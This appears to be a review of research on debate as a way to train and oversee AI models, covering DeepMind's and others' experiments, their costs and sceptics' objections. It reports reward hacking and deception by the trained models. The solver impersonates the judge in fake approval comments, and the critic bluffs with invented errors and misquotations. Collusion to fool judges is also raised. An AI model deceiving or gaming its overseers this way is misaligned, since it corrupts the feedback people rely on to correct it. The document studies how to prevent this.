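In 2026 four researchers published a progress update on training in which the proposer chooses its own answer. Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each solution was correct. In the short version of the debate, the critic spoke once. In the long version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke last. The critic was always rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

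The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose under every method. With the 8B judge, its accuracy after debate training was between that of two comparison runs, one in which the judge rewarded the proposer without a critic and one in which an answer key supplied the reward. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the researchers could not distinguish the methods' results, because this judge could already recognise nearly every correct solution before training.

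In the long version, meanwhile, the 8B judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to emphatically call every solution incomplete or unproven, whether or not it had found an error. It had also learned to approve a solution in its first speech and denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same pattern appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

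The proposer could still improve because training compared several attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of eight attempts are right, and after the critic's attack the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.125, so a right solution scores 0.075 above average and a wrong one 0.075 below. Training still favours right solutions, but the signal is weak. A judge that accepted 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones would give a signal four times as strong. If the critic's tricks worked equally well against every solution, there would be no signal.

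These runs are preliminary. The researchers reported a single random seed and had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. The proposer also started out close to the best possible score on these problems. The researchers capped the length of its reasoning, which made it weaker than it needed to be, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that they did so because of the high starting score. Elasky and colleagues had a similar difficulty in their tests without training, and abandoned several sets of questions because their models already solved nearly all of them. They abandoned others because too many of the supplied answers were wrong.

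### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which used harder problems, similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems, which the debater never trained on. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The set-up imitates a company that uses its previous model to grade the next one.

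The experiment compared four ways of rewarding the solver, whom the paper calls Alice:

- **A.** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. This is ordinary RLAIF.
- **AB.** A critic, Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge decides.
- **ABA.** Alice also replies to Bob's critique before the judge decides.
- **RLVR.** Alice works alone, and a program checks her answer against a key. This shows roughly the best result that a judge could hope to match.

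The judge votes eight times on each solution. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. One model plays both roles and can reason in private before it writes the text that the judge and the other player see. To train a turn, a program keeps the earlier turns fixed, samples several versions of that turn, and plays each one through to a verdict. The answer key influenced training only in the RLVR run.

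| Training method | Number of runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| A (judge alone) | 3 | 72.6% |
| AB (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR (answer key) | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge alone and the answer key, or about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The size of the gap is also uncertain because it depends on a single RLVR run.

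The two setups differed more after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, Alice's accuracy then fell while her reward kept rising. Under debate, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, and so would not know when to stop training.

### How Alice fooled the judge, and what Bob changed

Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.63. If Alice then learns to fool the judge, so that it accepts all 70 right solutions and 28 wrong ones, her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.98 while the MCC falls to 0.22. The MCC fell steadily during training with the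 judge alone, but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

Without an opponent, Alice learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, or the absent Bob, approving her solution. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one published example, a boss delivers nine letters during the day, in order, each on top of a pile, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 arrives straight after lunch, so she counted only the ways that letters 1 to 7 could remain in the pile, and answered 128. Her solution described an imaginary Bob who "can't find flaws" and predicted an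 "easy win". The judge accepted it. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. The correct answer, which includes those cases, is 704.

Debate training did not produce this kind of trick, although Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Bob's best critiques did what the 2018 proposal hoped for. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. She used a condition that the three numbers must meet but that isn't sufficient, and got a minimum of about 15.86. Bob pointed out in a few sentences that no three numbers can reach that value, and the judge rejected the answer. (The true minimum is about 15.97.)

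Alice's tricks may also generalize more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, hacking came sooner. The RLVR reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, while the reward from a language-model judge was almost the same on both. Their explanation is that a flaw in the judge is much the same for every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model could therefore learn to fool the judge everywhere from a few problems where this is easy.

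### Critics who hack the judge

Bob can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, he exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques. He won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. When Bob always wins, Alice gets zero reward for right and wrong answers alike, which is the extreme form of the problem with spurious attacks in the earlier payoff example. Kenton and colleagues noted in a blog post about the work that Bob also has a built-in advantage, because he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive any critique.

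They solved the problem by capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. The different caps gave similar results. But they believe that current models will hack by default when they play the critic, unless the rules restrict the players. They regard the cap as a compromise, since Bob may be unable to explain a subtle error in 100 words.

Even with the cap, Bob's behaviour fell short of the ideal. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the question, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. One version of his prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely by the end. Another version told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Training led to the same behaviour with both prompts because Bob learned to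 do what was rewarded.

In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues defend letting Bob lie. Developers deploy only Alice's first answer, as in the 2018 scheme, so Bob's job is to test her as hard as possible, like "a highly motivated defense attorney". Kenton and colleagues were still disappointed with Bob, who relied on bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws.

Bob's behaviour also matters because the same network plays both roles, so the model that answers users has practised bluffing as Bob. The bluffing might stay in the critic's role, but the experiment did not test honesty outside the game, and Kenton and colleagues list deception among the topics for future work. Separate networks would avoid the problem but would use twice the memory.

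Another of their experiments suggests that this judge is hard to persuade of the truth. They froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions well when his reward depended only on that, but he improved slowly when it depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been slow to change its position. Either way, a critic that can recognise an error doesn't automatically learn to convince a weaker judge of it, and debate needs both abilities.

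### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Judge and solver both did best under ABA, followed by AB and then A. Alice's accuracy under ABA came close to her accuracy under AB with the normal judge. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no advantage for ABA over AB. An extra turn by a strong model can therefore make up for some of the judge's weakness, at least in this range.

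The speeches were less encouraging than the scores. Against the weaker judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. In ABA, Alice replied in capital letters and made accusations of her own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both players. The researchers called this a tentative sign in favour of extra turns, but said they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

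In a second test, prompts initially told the players to mislead. One told Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution that led to a wrong answer. At first she complied, sometimes clumsily (she once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"), and her accuracy was very low. Training raised it to nearly the same peak as without the prompt, with or without Bob. Solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge, so she learned to ignore the instruction.

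Bob was harder to train out of misleading the judge when his prompt told him to do it. With the weaker judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training, because the judge believed him and he was rewarded for it. The judge's verdicts became worse, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against a normally instructed Bob.

The test gives little evidence about a model that already has misleading aims of its own. Training can quickly make prompted behaviour unrewarding, whereas a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave well during training and differently afterwards. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild. They add that two players that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so debate training has to start from a model that would not do this.

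The paper lists other limits. Competition problems have definite answers, and persuasive but false arguments may be much harder to detect on questions of value or taste. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. When Bob found a flaw in the reasoning, the answer could still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. Debate is supposed to let the judge check just one step, so this removes part of its advantage. The judge and the debater are also similar models, unlike a person and a superhuman system. Finally, the researchers do not know why debate kept the judge's verdicts stable, or why accuracy levelled off below RLVR.

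No person judged any of the debates. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues say that people would design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol, while models supplied the verdicts.

### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

The DeepMind runs used a simple exchange of speeches and did not split claims into subclaims. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, AAAI symposium, 2026) tried to train the more elaborate prover-estimator game, in which an estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims.

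They used questions about long stories again. Both players began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both much stronger, decided the truth of the final subclaim by majority vote. The estimator learned after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to those decisions, and the prover learned after every fifth batch, in line with the theorists' advice. The paper compares each assumption of the theory with what happened in training:

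| Assumption in the theory | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its errors fluctuated, with no consistent improvement |
| The prover splits claims in a stable way | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support |
| Each player adapts to the other | The prover barely changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero |
| The final check is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

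Guan and Hou conclude that an equilibrium can exist in theory without being reachable by training, and that the failure was not due only to the small scale of their experiment. The first claim is plausible, since the proof does not cover training, but their evidence for the second is weak. In a sample debate, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability close to one half, although it could read the story, and the prover's subclaims did not follow from one another. This suggests the models could not yet do the task, so the experiment hardly tested how the incentives would affect models that can.

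Larger models did not help, but the largest had only about 8 billion parameters and took four days to train for 120 rounds. The debates were also shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol can defeat obfuscated arguments, which is its main purpose. Guan and Hou did not report accuracy on the original questions. The theorem also allows the estimator far more computing power than the prover, but here the two models started out identical. A fairer test would first check that the estimator can learn accurate probabilities and that the prover can split a claim sensibly, as Guan and Hou propose to do next.

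### Where trained and untrained tests disagree

In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N tests, a critic helped, but optimising it added almost nothing. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, a critic (Bob) that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. They concluded that training Bob together with Alice is essential.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Alice was under more optimization pressure. The judge and the frozen critic don't change, so over many training steps Alice can learn what gets past both of them. Alice's habit of impersonating the judge works on any problem, whereas a proposer under best-of-N sampling can't carry a trick from one question to the next.

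Neither result is conclusive. Kenton and colleagues give the finding about frozen critics in one sentence, without figures, and do not say which models served as critics. Arcadia's study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from optimising the critic. A direct test would train Alice once against a critic frozen at the start and once against a critic that keeps learning, with the same judge and problems, and compare how quickly the judge's MCC falls in each run.

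The disagreement about rebuttals is easier to explain. They had no measurable effect in the untrained debates of Elasky and colleagues, even with the weakest judges, so the judge's weakness cannot fully explain why they helped in ABA. The critic's behaviour is a more likely explanation. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree with the proposer, who therefore seldom had to answer false charges. In the DeepMind runs with a weakened judge, Bob had learned to make things up, and a rebuttal let Alice point this out. Rebuttals may therefore fix a problem that training creates.

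Who speaks last may also matter. Alice speaks last in ABA, but in the long version of the Qwen experiment the critic spoke last and used its final statement to denounce solutions it had just approved. The researchers suggested having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique was spurious. The penalty would require a judge that can recognise spurious critiques, which the 8B judge could not do reliably.

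## What each technique would need to regain the properties

Kenton and colleagues designed their training game for oversight, but the more widely used techniques mostly had other aims. The table compares each of these techniques with the four properties. "Never aimed at" marks a property that the designers were not pursuing, so the technique lacks it without having lost it.

| Technique | Weak judge | Zero-sum incentives that favour honesty | Alignment preserved through distillation | Human checks and correction |
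|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative debate | Never aimed at: equals vote | Never aimed at: no agent gains by exposing an error | Never aimed at | Never aimed at, though people can read the transcript |
| Language-model judging | Partly present: most judges are at least as strong as the model they grade | Absent: nobody attacks the answer | Absent: no tests over repeated rounds | Partly present: people write principles and inspect the finished model |
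| Self-play with fixed rules | Never aimed at: a program decides | Partly present: zero-sum, but a player can win by bluffing | Never aimed at | Never aimed at |
| Verifier training | Partly present: a small verifier in prover-verifier games | Partly present: a sneaky prover, but only with an answer key | Untested by Deep Cogito, never aimed at elsewhere | Partly present: experts grade early examples |

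Developers could close several of these gaps with small changes, but the change often turns the technique into debate.

### Cooperative debate

The smallest change that would give Du and colleagues' method a weak judge is to replace the vote with a final decision by a less capable model or a person. This alone would achieve little, because the agents would still gain nothing by exposing an error, and a judge can't weigh an objection that nobody raises. Adding more speakers on the same side does not replace an opponent. When Elasky and colleagues gave their judge two independent consultants instead of one on programming problems, this did not close the gap to debate for the larger Qwen pair.

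The developer therefore also has to give the copies of the model opposing rewards. One copy proposes an answer, a second attacks it, and the third is no longer needed. The critic gains whatever the proposer loses, and the developer trains both over many such games. The method is then the same as debate, and the evidence for it comes from debate training on mathematics.

This change gives up the pooling of knowledge that made discussion useful, because a critic rewarded when the proposer loses has a reason to attack true claims as well as false ones. But the finished model takes less compute to run, because it answers alone in one call, while a discussion among three agents needed nine. A developer who wants both pooled knowledge and an adversarial check could let several copies discuss a question, then send the group's answer to a separate critic and a weaker judge. The copies would share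 a reward if their answer survived the critic's attack, so they would gain by correcting errors the critic could expose, but also by hiding them.

### Language-model judges

Elasky and colleagues suggest one answer, one independent critique and one verdict as the minimal unit for a judge that labels answers. Before relying on it, a developer should check that the critic outperforms the unaided judge and that the judge checks what the critic says, since these two conditions separated their successful pairings from the failed ones. Testing the critic requires questions with known answers, and testing the judge requires reviewing its replies. Their own review on code covered about 20 transcripts for each of four outcomes (right and wrong solutions, accepted and rejected), so reviewing the judge's replies should take a few hundred transcripts at most.

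This may be enough for grading a finished model, but it probably isn't enough for training, given how poorly frozen critics did in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs. The critic has to learn too, which turns the method back into debate.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for a cheaper remedy that keeps a single player, without success:

- They showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. They hoped that a wrong solution would be harder to pass off next to a right one, but the model learned to hack the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.
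- They made the solver number its steps and limited the length of each, so that the judge could check them one by one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. They suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

The first result suggests a risk for methods such as *MENLO* and *AudioRSI*, whose rewards come from pairwise wins, although the experiment was preliminary and covered one kind of task. The judge was comparing answers on qualities other than correctness, and an opponent that makes no arguments cannot correct that.

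To restore the link between the judge's verdicts and human judgment, the developer has to train the judge on human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed, and keep comparing its verdicts with human ones as the debaters improve. Adding a critic does not restore this link. Collecting the human verdicts adds a labour cost that ordinary RLAIF avoids.

### Self-play

SPIRAL's games already have opposed payoffs, but they don't reward players for saying true things. The smallest change is to also reward players for making correct claims. If a program can check the claims, the result is RLVR with an opponent. If not, a judge has to decide between the players' arguments, and the game becomes debate, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

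Either change removes the main attraction of self-play. In a game like poker, the players can't influence how the chips are counted, and the supply of games is unlimited. By contrast, judging whether an answer is true requires either questions with known answers, which are limited, or a judge that the players can learn to fool.

The program knows every card, so a halfway design could ask both players after each hand which card they held and reward correct reports. Bluffing would stay legal during the hand, but a player who lied to the overseer afterwards would miss the reward, and telling the truth would do no harm because the hand would be over. SPIRAL had no such reward. The design would reward honesty only about facts the program already knows, and finding out whether the habit extends to other questions would take an experiment. Leaving out games with hidden cards is simpler, but it gives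 the model no positive reason to be honest.

### Auditing verifiers and distilled models

An automated verifier can stay in use if people periodically audit its decisions. If 1% of the answers it accepts are wrong, a random sample of 299 accepted answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the sample must be about 30,000 answers for the same chance. At 11 minutes per answer, the length of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, these audits would take about 55 and 5,500 hours.

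Random audits catch common errors but usually miss rare ones. Training helps the auditor because it makes successful tricks common. Once Kenton and colleagues' solver was impersonating the judge or the critic in 90% of its solutions, a person who read five of them would almost certainly have noticed. For this to work, the developer has to repeat the audits during training and respond to any mistakes they find by returning to an earlier version of the model and adding the mistakes to the verifier's training data.

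An audit is a consultancy if the auditor sees only an answer and the model's defence of it. The developer can improve the audit by adding a critic's objections, which makes it a small debate with a human judge. A critic can also find faults in the verifier. Elasky and colleagues noticed in their transcripts that some problems in BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, had tests that did not match the specification, and they built a corrected version.

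Choosing which decisions to audit is a separate problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a person and an AI agent as two players and proves that, under certain structural conditions, minimal oversight is compatible with safety guarantees. A developer could combine this approach with debate, since it addresses when to check and debate addresses how. Any audit also depends on the model letting people act on the result, which Hudson's Corrigibility Transformation is meant to ensure.

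Auditing slows training and brings back the limits of human judgement. An auditor may reject a correct but unfamiliar proof. When experts disagree, the developer also has to decide whose verdict counts.

None of the changes described so far would show whether alignment survives distillation. For every technique, the smallest remedy is to compare each new model with its teacher before the new model trains or oversees the next one. The tests should cover refusal, honesty and acceptance of correction, under the training prompt and several others, because a trait may appear under only one prompt. They would catch measurable losses, but not losses of traits that nobody thought to test.

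### Compute, engineering and human time

Debate training is slower than training with a judge alone. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two players stable. About half of each batch trained the critic instead of the solver, and the solver needed more steps to reach its best accuracy. These figures can't be multiplied to get the total slowdown, because progress is not proportional to the learning rate.

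Adding a critic also means generating more text. Suppose a program samples eight solutions to a problem. Without a critic, the judge votes eight times on each solution. With one, the model also writes eight critiques before the judge votes. When it is the critic's turn to train, the model writes one solution and eight critiques of it, and the solver learns nothing from that problem.

Sharing one network between the two roles avoids doubling memory use, but Kenton and colleagues note that the roles may then interfere with each other's learning. They also found that debate made the software more complex and the training harder to run. The word limit on critiques is another drawback.

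Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N tests took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question because the researchers generated every branch of the game. Judging added only about $3 per question. Training would not incur this cost, because a training run follows only a few branches per question and carries what the model learns over to the next question.

Human judges are the larger obstacle. Debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were at most 600 words long, which takes under three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Sessions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* averaged about 1,000 words. Judging takes longer than reading, so the estimates in the table use Rahman and colleagues' figure of 11 minutes. They also use £16.93 an hour, the average pay in the first study's main debate experiment. That study kept only 507 of about 690 responses,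 partly because some participants failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

| Way of collecting 10,000 verdicts | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| One judge per debate, every response usable | 1,800 | £31,000 |
| One judge per debate, responses discarded at the study's rate | 2,500 | £42,000 |
| Three judges voting on each debate, responses discarded at the same rate | 7,500 | £127,000 |

These costs are for members of the public judging short debates about settled facts. Specialists who can judge a research plan earn more and would need longer. The totals would still be small beside the cost of training a leading model, so a developer could afford to calibrate a judge on human verdicts. But people could not supply the reward itself, because a training run with a million verdicts would take them about 183,000 hours, or some 90 years of full-time work for one person.

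Ending a debate early can make the verdict less accurate. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lost a little of their score for each extra round, to discourage long sessions. In a third of their wrong verdicts, they had stopped after a single round or straight after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond. Having an opponent does save some time, since the debates were 68% as long as the consultancies.

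Another way to get more from human judges' time is to give more weight to confident verdicts. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether weighting training signals by raters' confidence would improve alignment. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that this may help with human judges but not with model judges.

### When oversight costs accuracy, and when it may add some

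A developer who has an answer key gives up some accuracy to get oversight. On competition mathematics, debate closed less than half of the accuracy gap between a judge alone and the key. OpenAI's prover-verifier game reduced accuracy while making solutions more legible (a "legibility tax"), though a separate translator may avoid most of that loss. If the developer wants only correct answers, the key is better and cheaper. One reason to use oversight anyway is that the key does not show whether people can follow the reasoning.

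Without an answer key, the baseline is plain RLAIF, and debate may improve accuracy as well as oversight, as it did for Kenton and colleagues' solver. But they showed this only on mathematics, and they think debate is most needed for summaries of long documents or of a coding agent's work, open-ended research, and decisions that trade one value against another.

More AI tasks are likely to fall into this second group. Li and colleagues, who designed the protocol based on block sensitivity, argue that automatic rewards become harder to provide as tasks grow broader and more complex, and that many of these tasks have subjective or vague goals that need human judgement. The economic case for debate should therefore grow stronger, and developers may adopt it because it improves their models.

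The same incentive could cause debate to lose its safety properties again. The gain on mathematics did not require a truthful critic or a human verdict. A developer who wants only accuracy would have no reason to pay for human judges, audits or tests of honesty outside the game, so someone would have to require them for their own sake.

### Plans to use debate, and the sceptics' reply

Google DeepMind (2025) names amplified oversight as its way of training AI systems to pursue the right goals. Amplified oversight means being able to tell whether a system's answers are good, with AI systems helping to provide the feedback, for example through debate. Google DeepMind's example is move 37 in one of AlphaGo's games, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played and which even expert players did not recognise as good at first. Kenton and colleagues' experiment also comes from Google DeepMind.

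UK AISI approaches debate through safety cases. Its alignment team's research agenda states that "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The team plans to sketch the safety argument a promising method would need, find the gaps, and turn them into well-defined problems for existing fields such as complexity theory. The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues is one of these sketches. *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) describes the team's initial focus as training honest AI systems, using theory about where training settles and experiments on where it ends up. The institute also wants to fund outside work, with improvements to debate among its priorities.

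These are research plans, and their proponents do not claim that the method is ready. Jacob Pfau, a member of the UK team, said in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that existing methods cannot supervise systems on tasks beyond human judgement, even if deliberate deception is not a concern.

Sceptics doubt that more research of this kind will help. One objection is that debate needs a judge who tries to find the truth, which is safer to assume of a person than of a model. If developers use each generation of models to judge the next, sceptics expect every generation to be at most as well aligned as the one before. Defenders answer that alignment could also improve, because a more capable model is better at finding situations in which its successor would misbehave, and developers can then train on them. Neither side has evidence from repeated generations. The objection explains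 why human verdicts matter more than their small number suggests, since they are the only part of the process that does not come from an earlier model.

Experiments on current systems cannot show that refuting a lie will remain easier than telling one when systems are far more capable than people. They are still useful, because a protocol that fails with today's models has little chance with stronger ones. Researchers have already changed the rules because the critic learned to denounce every solution.

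The broadest objection is that debate is just a more elaborate form of training on approval. On this view, such training only makes bad outputs less likely, as the continuing success of jailbreaks shows, and does not make a system care about what its users intend. Defenders reply that the theorems assume only that the debater is capable and that honesty wins the game, not that the debater has good aims, though they accept that training may not find the honest strategy. They also see a use for debate that does not depend on training. After an agent finishes a task, two models can debate what it did, and a person can read the result. This can expose a harmful action but cannot prevent it, so this use too depends on low stakes.
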